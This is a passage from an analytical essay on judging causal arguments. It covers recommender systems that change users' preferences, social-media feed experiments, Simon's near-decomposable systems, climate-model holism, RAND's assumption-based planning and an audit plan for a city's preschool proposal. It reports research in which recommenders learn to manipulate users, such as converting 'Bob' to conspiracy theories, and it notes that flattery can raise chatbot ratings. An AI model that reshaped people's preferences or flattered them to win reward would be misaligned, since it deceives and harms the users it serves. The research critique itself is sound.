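The long-run recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had produced and worst when judged by the other two sets of preferences. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

The simulation was deliberately built so that a recommender could do better by moving users towards certain preferences, since users with those preferences chose more predictably. The result shows that a recommender can learn to exploit such an opportunity when one exists, but not how often one exists on real platforms. Showing users random items also shifted their preferences, in the opposite direction from the long-run recommender.

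An auditor would have to work with forecasts instead of true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained the unpenalised long-run recommender on their model's simulated users, the model estimated the recommender's total across the three scores at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so an auditor relying on the model would have chosen the better system but badly underestimated the problem with the other.

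### When the system can change its own judge

Computer scientists often describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process. A system in state s takes an action a, reaches a new state, and receives a reward determined by a fixed function R. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change. They add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change both s and θ.

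The same action can now be good according to one θ and bad according to another. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and gives it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If showing him nothing scores zero, the total after H steps is

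−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

which is positive from the third step on. A system that adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

A reviewer needs a baseline to judge whether a system influenced someone, and Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing. A system influences a person if it changes how θ is likely to develop compared with that baseline. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

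They prove a theorem that generalizes Bob's case to problems with two possible reward functions, predictable effects and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the period is long enough. This is because the gain keeps adding up until it outweighs the one-time loss of reward from changing the person.

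Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will recommend it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that plan further ahead.

### Plan A scores 6, and Plan B scores 4 or 9

Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two plans. Plan A leaves people's preferences alone, and Plan B changes them.

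| | Score by the old preferences | Score by the preferences the plan produces |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 6 |
| Plan B | 4 | 9 |

Plan A scores 2 points higher if both plans are judged by the old preferences, but Plan B scores 3 points higher if each is judged by the preferences it produces. So two reviewers could agree on every causal link in both plans and still choose differently.

The table leaves out how people with Plan B's preferences would score Plan A. If they would give it 2, the old and new preferences favor different plans. If they would give it 10, Plan A scores higher by both the old preferences (6 to 4) and the new ones (10 to 9), but a system that judges each plan by the preferences it produces still picks Plan B (9 to 6). Carroll and colleagues note that adding up rewards as people feel them can lead to this kind of mistake.

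Comparing 6 with 9 also assumes that a point means the same thing before and after the change. If Plan B only makes people rate more enthusiastically, the higher score may not mean they are better off.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people might reasonably object to, and others are so restrictive that they often allow only doing nothing. The table applies five of these objectives to the two plans, treating Plan A as equivalent to having no system.

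| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Plan A |
| Current | The person at each moment | Plan B, once later gains outweigh early losses |
| Final | The person at the end, looking back | Plan B |
| Informed | The person with good information and sound reasoning | Depends on what that person would want |
| Agreement | Every version of the person who could result | Plan A |

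The best argument for **initial preferences** is that a system can't improve its score by changing the preferences it is judged by. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their preferences. If a therapy chatbot serves a user's initial preferences and those include unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns. A system that serves initial preferences may even change people to satisfy wishes they will later give up. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life after he has come to hate it.

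Judging a recommender system by the preferences its users would have developed without it allows for some natural change. But this standard gives the system no credit for helping people improve faster than they would have alone, and it requires working out what users would have preferred without the system.

Counting **current preferences** respects the person living through each moment. It is also close to what a recommender does when it adds up clicks, and under this standard the recommender converts Bob.

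The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave another reason for doubt in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, and so no longer minds going without. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and argued that such contentment is poor evidence that people have lost nothing. If a feed stops showing local news and its users stop missing it, they may be satisfied for the same reason. But adapting isn't always a mistake. Someone who can no longer run because of an injury may come to love swimming, and it would be odd to discount that pleasure because the injury led to it.

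The strongest argument for using **final preferences** is that people often understand a choice better afterwards. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as having a first child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and it may change what they care about most, so their earlier preferences are a doubtful guide. But a system that needs approval only at the end can use any means to get it. Carroll and colleagues see a similar danger in training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, because flattery can raise the ratings.

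**Informed preferences** could in principle rule out both Bob's conversion and the fox's excuse. But nobody can observe them, so someone has to decide what information the imagined person should have and how they should reason. Paul's argument is also a problem, because if people can learn what an experience is like only by living through it, no information given beforehand will be enough.

**Agreement** is the most cautious standard. Under Carroll and colleagues' version, a system may act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could reach. No version of the person then has grounds to wish the system had never existed. Plan B fails because it scores 4 instead of 6 under the old preferences. Many useful systems would fail too, and any version of the person that the system could create can veto a change. If the system could turn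 someone into a fanatic, the fanatic could block a change that every other version of the person would welcome.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise that gives each self some weight and averages their evaluations. If Plan B's new preferences get weight w, Plan B scores 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w, which beats Plan A's 6 when w > 0.4. This makes the disagreement precise, but people still have to choose w. Someone deciding about their own life may have the right to choose it, though it is less clear why a company should choose it for its users.

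### Feeds in the 2020 election

Experiments can help show whether real feeds change people. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that replacing the usual ranking with a newest-first feed led people to spend much less time on both platforms and see more political and untrustworthy content.

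Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that other experiments in the project showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts, and that neither change reduced polarisation. Summarising these results, the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* suggested that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

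That suggestion depends on another causal claim, that an effect of the algorithm would disappear when researchers turned it off. Most people in the experiments had already used these feeds. If years of use had changed them permanently, turning the algorithm off for the length of an election campaign would have shown no effect.

### A week of less hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed feeds on X without the company's help. In 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered posts as they arrived. A language model picked out political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension changed feeds during the last seven.

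*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, the 2024 preprint by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, gives the detailed results. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down raised warmth by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding more lowered it by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation.

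The comparison makes a small effect sound large, since the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether the two-degree change lasted a month. Surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger of about five points out of 100 that did not appear in the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the emotional effects were brief, but the final survey asked a different question, about how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media that week.

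The two treatments had similar effects, although one moved about 85 posts a day and the other added only 11. Doubling a change to the feed may therefore not double its effect. Neither treatment detectably changed how much people used X, so the experiment offers little evidence that polarising users benefits the platform.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm that X actually used. In the summer of 2023, they assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Before that, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. Both effects are given in standard deviations.

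| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policies and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

Only the first, second and fourth effects of switching on were statistically significant. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect from switching off, because that group was three times as large.

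These results do not establish that the algorithm's effect is permanent, because Gauthier and colleagues did not turn it on and then off for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and may also have differed in ways that no survey recorded. The result held after adjusting for the recorded differences, but an unrecorded difference, such as in the desire for control, could still explain part of it.

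They propose that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and that those accounts then keep influencing them. There is good evidence for the first claim. After the experiment, people whose algorithm had been switched on had followed accounts that would have given them 60% more conservative posts even in a chronological feed.

For the second link, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which researchers paid young Americans to follow progressive-minded video creators and answer quizzes about them. The participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. But people earning $20 a quiz probably watch more closely than ordinary followers, so the result may overstate the link's usual strength.

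Elster expected adaptive preferences to reverse when people got their old options back, and preferences based on learning to last. If the mechanism is right, switching off the algorithm doesn't restore the old options, because the chronological feed is still full of newly followed activists. A conservative shift that persists on that feed therefore doesn't show, by Elster's test, that the new preferences are based on learning.

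Researchers could tell these explanations apart by turning the algorithm on for a group of people who use the chronological feed, then later dividing them at random into three groups. The first would keep the algorithm, the second would return to the chronological feed, and the third would return to it and also unfollow the accounts they had added. If attitudes reverted only in the third group, the added accounts would explain why the change persisted in the second.

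### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can establish that a feed changes people, estimate by how much, and test whether the change reverses. Piccardi and colleagues needed only a browser extension, and Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X already offered. Long-term effects are harder to measure because people leave studies and companies change their algorithms without telling anyone.

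Surveys of individuals can also miss changes in how people interact. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made political debate as a whole less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on individual polarisation. The analysis assumed that people on a chronological feed would see only political leaders they had already reposted, so the result still needs testing with real users.

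These experiments don't show that a company profits from changing users' opinions. X's algorithm raised engagement and shifted opinions, but it could have raised engagement simply by showing popular posts. An auditor would need to show the same posts to people whose attitudes had and had not shifted, and find that the shift made the first group engage more, which none of these experiments did.

The causal results can't show whether a shift in preferences was good. In Bob's example, the numbers would be the same if the system had persuaded him to exercise and he had gone from hating it to loving it. Many people would pay for that system even though they would ban the one in the example. Carroll and colleagues argue that even complete knowledge of people's preferences and how they change would not settle which preferences should count.

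A company could ask users beforehand which changes to their preferences they would accept. That would give people more control than they have now and would probably rule out the conspiracy theories. But users would be deciding based on their initial preferences, so they might reject changes they would later have been glad of.

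## What the cases share and where they differ

The ten cases differ in who chose how to divide the argument and in which parts of it those people could test. A company that asks users in advance which changes they would accept leaves that one judgement to the users.

| Case | Who divided the argument | What people could test early | Did anyone test the composition claim? | What people missed | What exposed it |
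|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition in Bangladesh | Evaluators, after the project closed | Attendance, who bought the food | Yes, by matching children inside and outside the project | Relatives' control over food, mothers' lack of money and time | Household surveys |
| Job training | Researchers | Early jobs and earnings | Yes, against nine years of records | Effects that the first few quarters did not capture | The trial's long-run results |
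| Heart drugs | Doctors | Whether the drugs suppressed extra beats | Yes, after doctors had prescribed them widely | Harm from the drugs themselves | A trial that counted deaths |
| College subsidies, small classes | Economists and legislators | Effects in small studies, the supply of teachers | In a simulation for subsidies, after launch for classes | Lower graduate pay, transfers from private schools | An economic model, statewide records |
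| Reactors | Engineers | Failure rates of parts | Only by waiting for accidents | Shared causes such as fire | A fire and an outside review |
| Climate policy | Nordhaus | Climate equations, some damages | Only inside the model | A carbon cycle that failed at low emissions | Critics who replaced parts |
| AI debate | The debater making the claim | Small claims that a judge could check | Only after a rule change | Errors that neither side could find | Debaters who knew the answers |
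| Language models | Researchers | Effects of policies already studied | No | Choices that an AI agent never reported | Tests with known answers |
| Stockholm's charge | Politicians and researchers | Traffic | Yes, in a seven-month trial | Why support rose | Nothing yet |
| Recommender systems | Researchers | Effects of a feed over some weeks | Partly | Followed accounts that outlast the algorithm | Separate tests of switching on and off |

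Only four rows have a plain "yes" in the composition column. In Bangladesh and with the heart drugs, the answer came after the policy had spread, and the job-training test used a trial that had ended years earlier. Only Stockholm got its answer in time for a decision, because traffic responds to a charge within weeks.

### When checking the parts worked

Local evidence often helped. Admissions lotteries in New Haven overturned the first claim in the preschool argument, and household surveys in Bangladesh showed who bought the food. But local evidence about one link doesn't reveal effects that bypass it. In the heart-drug trial, doctors confirmed the first link in every patient, and the drugs still killed people through another path.

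Riverside is an exception of the opposite kind, because data from three other places predicted its results well. The difference in local employment cancelled out. A reviewer should therefore worry more about whether the programme would have a different effect in a new city than about whether employment is lower there.

Access to the argument helped the critics of DICE, who could rerun the model with their own equations. It helped the Lewis committee much less, because the reactor study's reasoning was so hard to follow.

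People usually discovered missing paths by measuring the final outcome, but anyone could have found California's teacher shortage before the launch by comparing the number of teachers needed with the number available. This kind of check works when a policy uses up something countable, such as teachers or classrooms, but it would not have revealed the transfers from private schools.

Checking parts separately should work best when they barely affect each other. People learned a lot by revising DICE part by part even though its climate and discounting updates overlapped heavily. This was possible because a computer can run the parts in every combination. A city can't test every combination of its policy's parts, so it needs to know how strongly they are connected.

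### Simon's rooms and walls

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the standard account of such connections. It calls a system nearly decomposable if the connections within its parts are strong and those between them are weak. Simon's example is an insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out within hours among the cubicles in a room, but take days to even out between rooms.

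In such a system, each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, but over a long period it depends on them only through totals or averages, such as the average temperature of the next room.

Take two rooms of equal size, one at 20 °C and the other at 10 °C. Each hour, the warm room cools by a fraction k of the difference between them, and the cold room warms by the same amount. After t hours the temperature of the warm room is

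15 + 5(1 − 2k)ᵗ

Someone who studied the warm room alone would predict 20 °C for ever.

| Warm room | After 1 hour | After 10 hours | After 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling (k = 0.001) | 20.0 °C | 19.9 °C | 15.7 °C |
| Strong coupling (k = 0.1) | 19.0 °C | 15.5 °C | 15.0 °C |

With weak coupling, the prediction is nearly perfect after ten hours, but after 1,000 hours it is off by 4.3 degrees, almost as bad as with strong coupling. A small, year-long preschool trial is like the ten-hour reading, and the forecast for 2066 is like the 1,000-hour one. Good short-term results for each part therefore don't show that the parts will stay separate for forty years.

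The second property, which is more encouraging, is that a reviewer may need only a few totals to describe how the parts affect each other in the long run. For example, students deciding whether to attend college respond to graduates' pay in general, so a single equation could roughly capture the feedback from a tuition subsidy.

Simon also gave an example of how much work separate checks can save. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about fifty billion billion tries to open. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, 500 tries are enough. A causal link that a reviewer can test alone is like a dial that clicks. Two links that interact are like dials whose correct settings depend on each other, so a click no longer shows that a dial is set correctly.

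He thought near-decomposability was common in societies, where departments of an organisation work much like rooms. He made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy. *Complex systems* (2011) adds that unions and business lobbies don't belong to any one part, since the same lobby may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy. Preschool has similar connections, because it draws on the same teachers as primary schools and changes how many hours parents can work.

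Simon admitted that people may notice mainly the systems that divide neatly, because the others are too hard to describe. Similarly, a neat causal chain may look complete because the influences it leaves out are too hard to describe.

### Whether anyone can test part of a climate model

Some philosophers think Simon's picture fails for the largest computer models, such as those that simulate the world's atmosphere and oceans, which are far bigger than DICE. *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (Lenhard and Winsberg, 2010) argues that scientists cannot work out how much each part of such a model contributes to its successes and failures. On this view, called confirmation holism, a test counts for or against the model only as a whole.

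They give three reasons. The parts exchange information constantly while the program runs, so its output comes from their interaction and not from adding up separate results. Programmers also add quick fixes, known as kludges, that suit only the current version of the model. Later parts depend on those fixes, which makes the fixes hard to remove. As evidence, they cite projects that ran many climate models side by side. The scientists had hoped to trace differences in the results to particular parts, but mostly postponed this.

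Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that scientists adjust uncertain numbers until the whole model matches the records, which lets errors cancel out. If one part makes the simulated world 1 °C too warm and another makes it 1 °C too cold, the overall temperature is right. Replacing the first part with a perfect one then makes the model 1 °C too cold, so the improvement looks like a mistake. An AI planner that fits its assumptions to past data could hide errors in the same way.

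O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do find such errors, as Lenhard and Winsberg partly concede. When an American model ran too warm with new emissions data, its developers reran it nearly 300 times and traced the problem mainly to the parts that produce clouds. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 models, some of which implied that ocean heat flowed the wrong way in much of the southern hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, and when they replaced the simulated cloud effects with observed ones, the implied heat flow was in the right direction.

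O'Loughlin offers another explanation for the disappointing comparison projects. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law" that anyone who wants to learn about cause and effect should make only one change to a model at a time. The comparison projects couldn't follow this rule. The first big one involved 31 modelling groups, whose models differed in many ways, and nobody knew the details of every model.

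These examples refute the claim that diagnosis is impossible. But the scientists could rerun a whole model or substitute measurements for one of its parts, and a city can't do either with its labour market. Another weakness is in Schneider's rule, since the effect of a single change can depend on what else has already changed, as it did with discounting in DICE. Lenhard's milder view, that holism comes in degrees, fits this evidence better than either extreme.

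### RAND's assumption-based planning

In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead by extending current trends, which is unreliable when the future is very uncertain. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe the alternative that they developed for it at RAND, an American research institute. Planners take an existing plan and look for the assumptions underneath it:

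1. They list the assumptions, including those that nobody has stated.
2. They pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period could break them.
3. They choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption failing.
4. They choose shaping actions, which usually make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. They choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

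Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car to explain the last two steps. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. Two of the preschool planner's assumptions might lead to the following entries, whose thresholds are invented.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
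|---|---|---|---|
| The city can hire enough good teachers | Fewer than 80% of new teachers are fully qualified | Pay for training places now | Keep the power to delay the next stage |
| Employers will still pay more for education in forty years | The pay gap between graduates and others shrinks for five years | Very little | Offer longer hours, which help parents earn more now |

There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method. Even following one plan for years would not be enough without a rival plan for comparison. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and report that parts of the Army did.

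The book adds anecdotes. In late 2000, for example, RAND's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth, and the market fell before the company had fully considered the alternatives. But Dewar helped develop the method and chose the examples, and nobody knows how often the method raised false alarms or missed an assumption that later failed.

Research on similar methods adds little. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American intelligence agencies were using such techniques more but not systematically evaluating them. Some of the reports that used them still left key assumptions unclear. *Dynamic adaptive policies* (Yzer, Walker and colleagues, 2014) compared a fixed plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with an adaptive one. The adaptive plan had the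 better balance of costs and benefits, which the paper calls a "first indication" from a single case.

Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list of assumptions with a note that the planners could think of no others, so that readers will add to it. In the car experiment, a warning that the fault tree was probably incomplete did not stop people from underrating the missing branches. Asking people to name additions may work better than asking them to estimate a category called "other", but the city should not rely on the note alone.

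### An ordered audit of the preschool plan

A city that has received the preschool proposal could check it in seven steps. The costs in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | Cases that support it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the argument independently | AI debate, language models | Two small teams for a week or two |
| 2. Search for omitted paths | Reactors, small classes | Several weeks of interviews |
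| 3. Test the links in this city | Bangladesh | A few months and a survey |
| 4. Test the composition claim | Heart drugs, job training | One to several years, and most of the budget |
| 5. Vary the estimates | Climate policy | A few days with a spreadsheet |
| 6. Check for a preference shift | Stockholm, recommender systems | Extra surveys, starting before the launch |
| 7. Set signposts for revision | Bangladesh, small classes | Monitoring, and sometimes delay |

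**Independent decomposition** comes first because people who have seen an incomplete list tend to trust it. Two teams should each write down how free preschool might affect the city's finances before either sees the planner's argument. A language model can help if it hasn't been given the argument either, though it may make the same mistakes as the planner. The teams should also use different methods. Walmsley's *The strategy of model building in climate science* applies similar advice from the biologist Richard Levins to climate research. Levins wanted scientists to use several kinds of model, including much simpler ones, instead of relying on a single, increasingly detailed one.

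**The search for omitted paths** starts by comparing the two teams' lists. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many paths both teams missed, using the same arithmetic biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake from two catches. Suppose one team lists 12 paths and the other 10. If 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 of them, so about one is missing. If only 4 appear on both, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 18, so about 12 are missing.

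The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will think of the obvious paths and overlook the obscure ones. So the city should also ask head teachers, nursery owners and parents what they would do if places were free. It should count the teachers and rooms the plan needs and find out who uses them now.

The city can start testing the links by measuring enrolment. A random sample of about 400 families is enough to estimate the share of children already in preschool to within 5 percentage points. If nearly all attend, free places can't bring in many more, as in New Haven. The city can also check whether qualified teachers would apply. It will have to rely on evidence from other places for the link from preschool to longer education, so it should compare their support factors with its own.

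The composition test costs the most. The city could offer places by lottery and compare the children who win with those who lose. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on an early outcome, it would need about 1,570 children in each group. At New Haven's cost of $24,200 per child, the winners' places would cost about $38 million. But a city that expands gradually has to turn some families away anyway, so the lottery would add only the cost of running it and following the children.

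To pick up wider effects, such as primary schools losing teachers, the city would have to assign whole neighbourhoods at random. This takes more children because neighbours resemble each other. If researchers test 30 children in each neighbourhood, and differences between neighbourhoods account for 5% of the variation in the outcome, they need

1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45

times as many. That is about 7,700 children in 256 neighbourhoods, more than most cities have. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 64 would do. Even this would miss competition for teachers between neighbourhoods, so several cities might have to run the test together.

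The city can run the **sensitivity check** on the earlier invented forecast of $800,000 a year in extra tax, of which the programme needs $600,000. If the true value of one of the four estimates behind the forecast is 25% below the estimate and the others are right, the programme only just pays for itself. If all four true values are below their estimates, a gap of about 7% in each has the same effect. The forecast is equally sensitive to all four, so the city should spend most on testing the one it knows least about, which is probably enrolment. It makes sense to do a rough version of this calculation before step 3 and a fuller one afterwards, with the new evidence and the added paths.

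**The preference-shift check** has to start before the preschools open, because free places might change how parents feel about working while their children are small, and those parents will later vote on the programme. The city could ask the same families before the launch and again two years later, "If free preschool cost you $100 a year in tax and let 500 more parents work, would you support it?" The council has to choose between the old and new answers only if they lead to different verdicts on the plan, and it should set a rule for choosing before it knows which answers favour the plan.

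**Signposts** are useful only if somebody has to act on them. The Bangladesh project left little time to act on its midpoint evaluation before expanding again. The city could instead require the council to vote on each expansion after the results arrive. If the plan is good and 500 places have yet to open, a one-year pause would deprive 500 children of a year of preschool. Pausing too readily is also a risk because early losses can fade, as California's did. The city should therefore decide in advance how long a bad result must last before it stops expanding.
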